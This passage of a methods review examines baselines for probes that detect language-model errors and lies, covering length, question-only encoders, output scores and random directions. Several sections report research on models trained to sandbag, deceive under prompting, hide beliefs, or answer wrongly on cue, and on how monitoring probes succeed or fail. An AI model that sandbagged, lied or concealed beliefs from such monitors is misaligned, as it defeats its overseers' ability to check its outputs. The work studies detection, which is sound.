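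When the text alone determines the label, the right baseline is a strong model that reads the text. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, studied an assistant that calls software tools and sometimes invents details the user never gave, such as the date of a flight. The conversation contains everything needed to detect these inventions. On calls by Qwen3-4B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.782, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model given only the text and trained on the same data reached 0.915. On unfamiliar tools, the probe fell to 0.616 and the text model to 0.884. The gaps are approximate because the text model's evaluation also included calls to the wrong tool, and the probe's did not. Still, they are evidence against the idea that this probe had access to information a careful reader lacks.

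A probe can serve as a text-only baseline if it is trained on the activations of a model that did not write the text, because that model acts only as a text encoder. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains logistic regression on the activations of such an "observer" model, averaged over the response tokens. If the observer's activations predict errors as well as the generating model's own, the generating model's internal state adds nothing to the prediction that another model couldn't extract from the text.

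For a claim about wording, the encoder should be small enough that it doesn't encode the facts being tested. A study can check this with Marks and Tegmark's cities statements, on which word patterns score at chance. If the encoder beats chance on cities missing from the training split, it encodes some geographic knowledge. The study should still report its score, but under a separate heading from the n-gram scores.

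### Length, and labels made by word overlap

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how far length alone goes in detecting wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of three datasets, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each answer against the reference. The simplest detector was the length of the graded answer. Two others used the mean and the standard deviation of length over ten further answers to the same question. These are the average AUROCs over the three datasets when the prompt contained five worked examples:

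| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of length over ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity (from token probabilities) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meaning over ten answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (variety of activations over ten answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
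| eRank (spread of activations) | 0.678 | 0.697 |

Length rivals most of the elaborate detectors but doesn't beat the best one. On Mistral, mean length beats all of them except semantic entropy. On Llama, it beats only eRank, and the spread of length works better than the mean. Picking the best length statistic for each model after seeing the scores would overstate the baseline's performance, but without examples in the prompt, even that choice trails semantic entropy by 0.08 on Llama and 0.07 on Mistral.

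Part of the length baseline's success may come from refusals, which the judge labels as wrong. Refusals are probably longer than correct answers, because they are full sentences rather than names or dates. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled wrong. A detector that only recognised refusals would have an AUROC of $0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.5 \approx 0.64$, compared with 0.687 for length on the same answers. An answer-only classifier would easily detect the refusals. A study can also report all scores with refusals left out.

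The much higher scores in older work come partly from the labels. Many studies decide whether an answer is correct with ROUGE-L, a measure from research on summaries that counts the words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. If the answer has $n$ words, the reference has $m$, and they share $L$ words in order, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L (F1)} = \frac{2L}{n + m}$$

and a common rule calls the answer correct from 0.3 upwards. Take the question of when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with the reference "1813". The answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has twelve words and scores 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels it wrong. Since $L$ can't exceed $m$, any answer more than 5.7 times as long as the reference is wrong by arithmetic, whatever it says. Errors also go the other way. "23 episodes" shares one of two words with the reference "24 episodes"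 and scores 0.5, which passes.

Janiak and colleagues had three people grade 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. The annotators agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" labels (a precision of 0.401), though ROUGE gave that label to nearly all the answers they considered wrong (a recall of 0.957). The GPT-4o-mini judge had the same recall and a precision of 0.736. The sample deliberately included many cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so 0.401 understates ROUGE's precision on a random sample. But ROUGE also rejects many correct answers across the full dataset. With no examples in the prompt, it counts 7.8% of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open as correct, while the judge counts 39.0%.

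These mistakes wouldn't matter much if they fell at random. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of label error. Errors unrelated to a detector's score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring one detector over another. Errors that depend on something the detector also depends on, such as length, shift its AUROC systematically. For example, if half of 100 answers are short and half long, and half of each group is correct, length has an AUROC of 0.50. If a grader then labels every long answer wrong and every short answer accurately, there are 75 "wrong" answers and 25 correct ones. Length now ranks 1,250 of the 1,875 pairs correctly and ties on the other 625, which gives it an AUROC of 0.83 although it still carries no information about correctness.

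Detectors built from probabilities benefit in the same way, because the probability of a whole answer is a product of numbers below one and so tends to shrink as the answer grows. Detectors that read activations can also track length. In tests by Janiak and colleagues, Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

For Mistral on NQ-Open, again without examples, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels, a fall of 26.8 points. The paper's headline figure of 45.9% is that fall divided by the lower score. Answer length had the highest AUROC of any detector in the comparison with ROUGE labels, at 0.934, but it fell further, to 0.634 with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences within Mistral's answers, which changes no facts, and detection AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

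The two studies disagree about how useful length is as a baseline once the labels are better. Santilli and colleagues compared seven labelling methods on four models and four datasets. Their length baselines were competitive with word-overlap labels but came last with labels from language-model judges, whereas Janiak and colleagues found length still useful with labels from a judge. Differences in prompts, models or the treatment of refusals could explain this. Length takes one line of code to compute, so researchers can test it on their own data instead of relying on either result. Both groups favour a language model as judge. Santilli and colleagues add that the judge needs checking against human labels on each new task, and that using the same model as judge and as part of the detector could reintroduce a shared bias.

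### Comparing detectors within length bands

A detector may correlate with length and still know something else. Because AUROC is a share of correctly ranked pairs, one can find out by counting only the pairs in which the wrong and the correct answer are about equally long. Sort the test answers into bands by length. In band $b$, let $w_b$ be the number of wrong answers, $c_b$ the number of correct ones and $A_b$ the detector's AUROC. The within-band score weights each band by its number of pairs:

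$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_b w_b\, c_b\, A_b}{\sum_b w_b\, c_b}$$

Here is an invented test set of 200 answers and two detectors that look equally good overall:

| Length of answer | Wrong | Correct | Pairs | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 tokens | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 6 to 15 tokens | 30 | 30 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| More than 15 tokens | 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
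| Same band | | | 2,600 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Whole test set | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Nearly three quarters of all pairs join answers from different length bands, and in those pairs length alone predicts the label well. Scoring each answer only by its band gives an AUROC of 0.76. Detector A scores slightly higher than that overall but is close to chance when length is held roughly constant, while Detector B keeps most of its advantage.

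The band limits should come from the training data, before anyone looks at test scores. Three bands are enough for a small study, since a test set of 80 items with the same mix would leave only about 416 pairs within bands, and those pairs share items. The length baseline should also be scored within bands, and if it still scores well above 0.5, the bands are too wide. A band in which all answers have the same label contributes no pairs. This happens to long answers labeled with ROUGE. Mistral's answers above 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, and banding can't correct labels that are wrong.

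A low within-band score also doesn't make a detector useless. If a model gives longer answers when it is wrong, a detector that flags long answers helps its users, but a word count would give them the same help.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

Question-only baselines suit studies of answer correctness because some questions are harder for almost any model, and a classifier can learn which ones. In the Mintaka dataset, Llama-3-8B answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of those asking for a number. A model may also do well on science and badly on history. Faulty answer keys create another pattern that a classifier can learn. ParaRel, a dataset of factual relations, lists "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's only field, so "mathematics" counts as an error. A classifier can learn to predict errors on every question about someone's field of work.

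In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) estimate how well a model's errors can be predicted from the question alone. They had Llama-3-8B answer each question and labelled the answers. They then encoded the questions with a 22.7-million-parameter sentence encoder and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors to predict Llama's errors. The encoder contains little factual knowledge and has no access to Llama, so the classifier's success should reflect properties of the question. They call the classifier's AUROC the approximate question-side effect (AQE). They subtract it from the AUROC of a probe on Llama's activations before the answer, and attribute the remainder to the model's awareness of its own knowledge.

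They also refined the datasets. They removed questions that offer two choices from HotpotQA, and they trained and tested on different topics for ParaRel and Explain (requests to explain a person or thing). For Mintaka, they removed yes/no and numerical questions and also trained and tested on different topics.

| Dataset | AQE | Probe | Remainder | AQE, refined | Probe, refined | Remainder, refined |
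|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(The remainders follow from the unrounded scores. The paper prints 0.085 for Mintaka, which doesn't match its own figures, and in one place gives HotpotQA the AQE of another dataset, HaluEval.)

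On ParaRel, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.89, but a tiny encoder reaches 0.83 without access to the model. Seo and colleagues find that the remainder, the probe's score minus the encoder's score (the AQE), grows after refinement, and they conclude that probes use more information about the model when the shortcuts are gone. The remainder does grow on three of the four datasets, but the refined sets also leave more room above the AQE. As a share of the distance from the AQE to a perfect score, the remainder grows only on HotpotQA, from 0.35 to 0.40, and on ParaRel it shrinks from 0.35 to 0.30. Testing on new topics removes the topic shortcut, but it also requires the probe to transfer to unfamiliar material.

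The subtraction assumes that the contributions of question and model add up. The ParaRel results allow a test of this. Besides the activations, Seo and colleagues used Llama's confidence in the first token of a one-word answer, which they take to carry mostly information about the model. Confidence alone reached 0.692, or 0.192 above chance. The question alone was 0.326 above chance. If the two added, a classifier with both kinds of information would score

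$$0.5 + 0.326 + 0.192 = 1.018$$

which is impossible. The actual classifier, which combined confidence with the activation, reached 0.890. Subtracting the AQE from that leaves 0.063 for the model's side, a third of what confidence achieves by itself. The two sources probably overlap, because a model tends to be less confident on hard topics, and an AUROC close to 1 has little room left for a second source to improve it.

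The remainder estimates what the activation adds to the question, not the amount of self-knowledge in a probe's score. The estimate is reasonable if the activation contains everything the encoder extracts from the question and the probe can find it. An addition test with the question-only score as its baseline doesn't rely on that condition.

### Removing the textual evidence

The baselines so far measure how well a text classifier does and leave the probe unchanged. Another option is to remove the textual cues from the probe's input. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study for ICML 2026, did this for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In such experiments the text often reveals the behaviour, for example in a system prompt that asks for it or in reasoning that mentions it. The study filtered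 out these tokens, as evaluations of output-only monitors already do. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

A second test used models trained to show a behaviour without putting it into words. Probes on these models scored 0.58 for bias, down from 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 (chance level) for sandbagging, down from 0.89. Training a model to behave this way may also alter its activations, so this test alone would not show that the scores fell because the text cues were gone. Together with the filtering results, it makes that the most likely explanation.

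None of the three settings concerns factual truth, and the consequences differ by label. Lie detection is closest to them, because researchers often obtain lies by asking the model for them. A probe trained on answers from a model told to be a conspiracy theorist can succeed by recognising the instruction. For answer correctness, the evidence to remove is refusals and phrases such as "I'm not sure". Short statements, such as those about cities, contain no text that labels them as false, and n-grams already cover any clues in the wording.

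Leaving out the activations over an instruction to lie does not remove the instruction's influence on a probe, because the activations over the answer already depend on it. A stricter version deletes the instruction, keeps the answer and runs the model on the shortened text. This removes the cue completely, but it may also remove the internal state that the probe was meant to detect, so a lower score could mean either that the probe relied on the cue or that the state is gone. A probe passes a hard test if it keeps its score on the shortened text while a text classifier on the same text drops to chance.

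When the cue is a format rather than a phrase, it may be impossible to delete, but researchers can instead vary it independently of the label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* crossed context and format in a two-by-two design to study probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises a test, and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks. For truthfulness, the equivalent is to write true and false items in every format and check that the probe ranks them correctly within each one.

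## Baselines that use the model's answers and token probabilities

Researchers who claim that a model's internal state contains more knowledge than its output shows need baselines that use the model's answers and token probabilities. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this extra knowledge "hidden knowledge" and requires that some method of scoring answers from the internal state rank them better than every possible method of scoring them from the output. This is hard to establish, because a probe that beats one output-based method may only have beaten a poor one. Researchers therefore need to compare the probe with the best output-based method they can find.

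Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report an extreme case. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Of the 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half contained one edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, which gives an accuracy of 0.50, while a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. But the model tended to score YES higher relative to NO when the conclusion was valid. The difference between the two scores, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.887, or 83% of the distance from chance to the probe's AUROC.

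### Scores from one answer

The simplest score is the log-probability of the answer. Perplexity averages it over the tokens, which removes the direct penalty on long answers. For an answer $a$ of $n$ tokens to a question $q$:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \log p(a \mid q)\right)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give a total log-probability of −1.02 and a perplexity of 1.41. Another option is the lowest log-probability of any single token, here −0.69, which helps when one name or number determines whether the text is true.

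Entropy also takes the rejected tokens into account. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, then

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

and the detector averages $H_t$ over the answer. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty rivals share the rest equally, it rises to 2.65, although the log-probability of the chosen token is the same.

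When the model must answer YES or NO, the natural score is the margin $m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$, where $z$ is a token's logit, the raw score the model converts into a probability.

P(True) turns any answer into a two-way question. A new prompt shows the model the question and its own answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, computes

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} e^{z_t} + \sum_{t \in \mathcal{F}} e^{z_t}}$$

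where $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ contain the tokens for "true" and "false" in all their capitalisations.

### Scores from several answers

Agreement across samples measures how often the model repeats itself. The researcher draws $k$ further answers at random and counts the share that match the original answer $a_0$:

$$c = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[a_i \text{ matches } a_0]$$

Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning, usually with a second model that checks whether two answers imply each other. If $p_g$ is the share of samples in group $g$, the score is $-\sum_g p_g \log p_g$. Suppose that, of ten answers about the capital of South Carolina, seven mean Columbia, two mean Charleston and one means Greenville. The semantic entropy is 0.80 whichever answer the user received, but agreement is higher for Columbia than for Charleston, so agreement can separate two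 answers to the same question.

The classifier from *How to Catch an AI Liar* asks the model questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt it in four steps:

1. They had a model answer science questions under system prompts that asked for either honesty or deception.
2. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with at least 1,000 answers for each label.
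3. After each answer they asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and recorded the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no".
4. They trained a logistic regression on these 50 numbers to predict whether the original answer was a lie.

### What makes an output baseline weak

The model that answered YES to every item in the logic task had a badly placed threshold. Its margins were all positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Such a threshold can hide a good ranking. If three valid conclusions have margins of 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5 and three invalid ones have 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the model answers YES six times. Yet eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs are in the right order, and a threshold of 2.25 gets five of the six items right. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold on 29 of their 30 argument structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy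 rose from 0.50 to 0.81. Placing the threshold at the median margin, which only requires knowing that half the items are valid, worked equally well. Marks and Tegmark had already set their threshold this way, so the weakness of their baseline must have another cause. AUROC avoids the threshold problem if the study records the margin as well as the YES or NO answer.

The position of the threshold depends on the prompt, so a single zero-shot prompt (one without worked examples) is a risky baseline. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer labels and their order across five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the margins moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the ranking changed much less. Four worked examples brought the 0.6-billion-parameter model's average margin almost exactly to zero and its accuracy to 0.82, but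 raised its AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.893. When the same model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, its accuracy reached 0.902, against 0.898 for the probe. A study that uses validation data to choose among 32 layers should also use it to choose among several prompts, including some with worked examples, and should refit the threshold for each prompt.

Reading the wrong answer tokens can ruin a score. With arbitrary letters as labels ("B" for supported, "A" otherwise), Qwen3-4B had a margin AUROC of 0.03 in one configuration, a nearly perfect ranking in reverse. Moving the threshold can't fix this, but a logistic regression on the margin could, by learning a negative weight. Labels such as YES and NO avoid the problem. When answering in free text, Qwen3-8B gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 answers, which limited its accuracy to 0.848. Restricting the choice to the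 two tokens raised accuracy to 0.943.

For longer answers, a study can use either the mean token score or the lowest one. Luo and colleagues tested both with Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about entities. The mean had an AUROC of 0.745, the minimum 0.854 and a probe 0.887, so switching from mean to minimum removes about three quarters of the probe's lead. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, the minimum reached 0.613 and the probe 0.822. P(True) stayed between 0.455 and 0.579 across both models and all four datasets in that comparison, whereas Wang found 0.657 to 0.726. Wang's models were instruction-tuned and Luo and colleagues' were not, which may explain the difference.

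### Training the baseline too

Luo and colleagues used labels to train their probe but not to compute any of their output scores. In such a comparison, part of the probe's lead may come from supervision rather than from access to the model's internals. To address this, Wang trained a small classifier on four output statistics, using the same labels and the same training and test folds as the probe. The statistics were the mean log-probability of all tokens, the mean and minimum log-probability over the final answer, and P(True). Wang fitted two kinds of logistic regression and a boosted-tree model and reported whichever had the highest AUROC, which favours the baseline.

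The task was to compute a number from a company's financial filings. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers:

| Dataset and model | Best single score | Classifier on four scores | Probe | Probe and scores | Agreement of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.651 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.792 | 0.820 |
| FinQA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
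| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| TAT-QA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.781 | 0.839 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.714 | 0.770 |

Training the output baseline cuts the probe's lead on FinQA from 0.119 to 0.052 for Gemma and from 0.059 to 0.015 for Llama. On TAT-QA, the trained baseline and the probe are statistically indistinguishable. In the addition test, adding the probe to the classifier on four scores yields a gain of 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA and 0.01 to 0.02 on TAT-QA, though Wang gives no intervals for these differences.

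Agreement beats every other method on Llama, including the probe. Wang leaves it out of the main comparison because it requires eight extra answers per question. That is reasonable for a claim about detectors that need little compute, but a claim of hidden knowledge needs the comparison with agreement. Wang provides some evidence on this point, since the probe's score on FinQA still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38 after a linear adjustment for all the confidence measures.

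The classifier should also use simple features of the text, since the text is part of the output. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the visible answer, such as length and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947 for Qwen3-4B on new material, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise.

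### Disagreements between probes and queries, from 2023 to 2026

Early studies compared probes with a single query and sometimes described the gap as lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined what the disagreements looked like in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that were already old at the time. A query ranked the possible answers by the probability the model gave them. A linear probe classified question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues divided the probability that each method gave to the correct answer into thirds and named the main kinds of disagreement:

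| Category | Probe | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation by the model | Unsure | Confidently wrong |
| "Deception" | Confidently right | Confidently wrong |
| Heterogeneity | Confidently right, or unsure | Unsure, or confidently right |

The study kept the word "deception" from earlier work and did not claim that the models intended to deceive. Only CREAK, a set of true and false claims, had many cases labeled "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. For GPT-J, the query and the probe scored 61.8% and 62.5% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), 84.1% and 88.6% on SciQ (science questions), and 50.4% and 71.0% on CREAK. A weighted average of the two raised the SciQ score to 90.5%, so each method got some questions right that the other missed.

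Liu and colleagues attribute the probes' advantage largely to better calibration, meaning that the probes' confidence more closely matched how often they were right, but they do not quantify its contribution. Calibration can raise accuracy on a two-way choice only if it moves items across the 50% line, and the accuracies alone do not show how often that happened. The BoolQ result suggests that a misplaced threshold played a part. Both models' queries scored 61.8%, and about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so both models may have said "yes" to almost everything.

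Liu and colleagues used one prompt per experiment and expected better prompts to change the results, especially on CREAK. They also noted that the probes had many training examples, while the queries had none. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers scored higher than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lower by 1.7 on BoolQ.

Later studies compare rankings instead. *Inside-Out* scores candidate answers from hidden states and from token probabilities, and Villuri and colleagues cite its 40% relative gap between the two on factual questions. In the logic task, their own gap between probe and margin was much smaller, at 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. Some lead for the probe is expected because the margin is itself a fixed weighted sum of the final activation, so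 with enough data, a probe that takes that activation as input should do at least as well.

Villuri and colleagues use the two scores to diagnose a model whose answers are at chance. If the margin AUROC is high, the threshold is wrong and fitting a new one will help. If the margin is at chance but the probe succeeds, the probe can recover a verdict that the output does not show. If both scores are low, a linear probe has nothing to recover. Both were low for the smallest Qwen3 model on the task of predicting where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid, at 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. With two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, so the small gaps there may not generalize to other tasks.

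Wang's results also show a larger gap between the probe and the trained output classifier, concentrated in the answers that look most certain. Among FinQA answers on which all eight further samples agreed, the classifier reached 0.540 to 0.646 and the probe 0.701 to 0.766. Selecting answers by agreement makes the task harder for output scores, because they tend to be high for all the selected answers. On TAT-QA the same subset contained only 44 to 74 wrong answers per model, too few to establish an advantage. Token probabilities in a long calculation mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, which may be why they miss more here than in the logic task, where the next token is the verdict.

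### Follow-up questions in *Did you lie?*

Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One was the classifier on 50 unrelated questions, and another was a separate language model that judged from the tested model's reasoning and answer whether it had lied. The other two were probes. The Apollo probe uses activations over the answer itself, and the Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation where the model replies to "did you lie?". The main test used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, paired with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying.

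A side experiment on 20 of the models used activations at the same follow-up answers in place of the 50 log-probability differences. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The log-probabilities did better on 17 of the 20 models.

This result shows that 50 output numbers can be a stronger baseline than a probe with a plausible but untuned design. It doesn't show that activations contain less information about lying, since the model computes its scores for "yes" and "no" from the final activation. The probe was a small neural network on one layer, fixed at 80% of the model's depth. It had to find a pattern among thousands of numbers per question, while the logistic regression had one number per question. Another layer, a linear probe or more training data might have reversed the order. Both detectors also used a threshold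 set to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot answers, so the scores partly measure how well that threshold carried over. On the same 20 models, the Apollo probe had a median of 0.855.

The ranking changed on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, such as an assumption that the user was female. The unrelated-questions classifier's median AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.62, and the Apollo probe's fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.52, so its threshold was also misplaced. The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

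### Matching by cost

A comparison of detectors should state what each one costs:

| Detector | Extra computation per answer | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, perplexity, entropy | None | None for ranking; a few to set a threshold |
| P(True) | One pass over a prompt with question, context and answer | None for ranking; a few to set a threshold |
| Classifier on output scores | The same pass, for P(True) | As many as the probe |
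| Agreement | Eight more answers in Wang's study | None for ranking |
| Semantic entropy | Several more answers and a comparison of their meanings | None for ranking |
| Unrelated questions | 50 short follow-up answers | At least 1,000 per class in *Did you lie?* |
| Linear probe | One weighted sum | Its training set |

The claim determines which of these resource requirements must match. For a claim about practical value, the relevant baselines are detectors that need no more resources than the new one. If reviewers can check 20% of the FinQA answers, Wang's probe finds 45% of Qwen's errors and the output classifier finds 38%. Both find 38% of Llama's errors, but the probe needs one fewer forward pass. An institution that uses a model through a company's interface usually can't read activations, so it has to choose among output scores. For a claim of hidden knowledge, the output baseline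 can use as many samples and forward passes as the researchers can run.

Drawing more samples can make a large difference to agreement, because with eight samples it takes only nine values. Qwen gave the same answer all eight times on 82% of FinQA questions, and agreement can't rank those answers against each other. Llama did so on only 36%, which probably helps to explain why agreement scores 0.820 on Llama and 0.651 on Qwen. If only 50 labels are available, the study should train the probe on those 50 and compare it with scores that need no training, because a probe trained on 2,000 labels doesn't show how well probing works with 50.

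### When the output can't be trusted

The case for probes is strongest when a model's output follows something other than the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this situation by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Changing the threshold can't correct this output, because the ranking follows Bob's rule.

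They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that each probe recovered, which has the same form as Garg's $U$. The best method recovered 89% using logistic regression on two activations, one with each possible answer appended to the prompt. When they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a classifier that follows Bob's answers and 0.87 for one that follows Alice's.

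Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output instead. Performance on Alice's prompts can't distinguish the two kinds of probe, because the truth and the output agree there. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer whose margin over chance on the training distribution is at least 95% of the best layer's.

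Their design favours the probe in one respect. Anyone who knows the cue can replace "Bob" with "Alice" and read a truthful answer from the output. If a method that reads the output may also change the prompt, the knowledge is not hidden in the sense of *Inside-Out*. The probe is valuable when nobody knows which prompt produces honest answers. The fine-tuning also taught each model the correct answers alongside the wrong ones, which made a representation of the truth useful during training. A model that acquired its errors in another way might not keep such a representation, and the weaker results on Cooney and colleagues' trained models are a reason not to assume that it would.

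## Baselines on the same activations, from random directions to tuned probes

To show that a detector makes better use of a model's activations, a study needs a baseline that uses the same activations. The options range from a probe with random weights to a linear probe tuned as much as the new detector.

### Contrast-consistent search and the free choice of sign

The usual reference for a probe is an accuracy of 50%, and it can be too low. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows why. It looks for a truth direction without using labels. For each yes-or-no question, the researcher writes one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and records an activation for each. Subtracting each group's mean keeps the probe from simply recognising the last word. The probe gives the two texts probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training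 minimises the average of

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for an answer and its opposite. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, so it penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 give the same loss. CCS can therefore find a direction that separates true answers from false ones without revealing which end is the true one. The usual evaluation settles this with the test labels: if the accuracy $a$ is below 0.5, it reverses all predictions and reports $1 - a$. This helps even a method that guesses. On $n$ balanced items, the expected score from pure guessing is

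$$\mathbb{E}[\max(a, 1-a)] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathbb{E}\left|a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

If researchers choose a direction's sign by which one scores better on the test items, random guessing averages 0.58 accuracy on 25 items, 0.54 on 100 and 0.52 on 400. With 100 items, about one guesser in 18 reaches 0.60 or more. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the sign on training items. If the direction's true accuracy is 0.70, a majority vote of eleven labelled items picks the right sign 92% of the time.

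### Random directions

The choice of sign accounts for only a few points of accuracy above 50%, but random linear probes do much better in some settings. They average about 75% on easy datasets, and CCS reaches about 95% where random directions do best. These numbers come from favourable conditions. The strongest results are for UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model built for question answering, and the experiments kept only datasets on which a supervised linear probe reached at least 90%. Random directions may do no better than guessing on harder data.

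A simple model shows what 75% means. Suppose one direction carries the label and the remaining variation spreads evenly over many others. Let $r$ be half the distance between the class means, divided by the square root of the total variance within the classes. A random direction with the better sign then has an average accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}$$

An average of 0.75 requires $r = 1$, so the label, or something correlated with it, accounts for half of the total variation. Beating 50% on such data is easy, so a method meant to find a truth direction should be compared with a few hundred random directions, using the same preprocessing and the same rule for choosing the sign.

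A direction that beats these baselines isn't necessarily unique. CCS finds one direction in UnifiedQA's activations that reaches 92% accuracy, and a second search restricted to directions at right angles to the first reaches 91%. Accuracy drops only slightly over twenty such searches in a row. However, removing the difference between the class means brings both CCS and supervised probes down to about 50%.

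### Why a supervised method should beat CCS

Beating CCS is weak evidence that a supervised detector is good, because CCS uses labels at most to choose its sign, while a supervised probe in a small study may learn from 280 labels. Burns and colleagues used a supervised linear probe as a ceiling for CCS rather than a competitor. A new supervised detector could score 0.80 against 0.70 for CCS and still do worse than logistic regression on the same activations, which might score 0.85.

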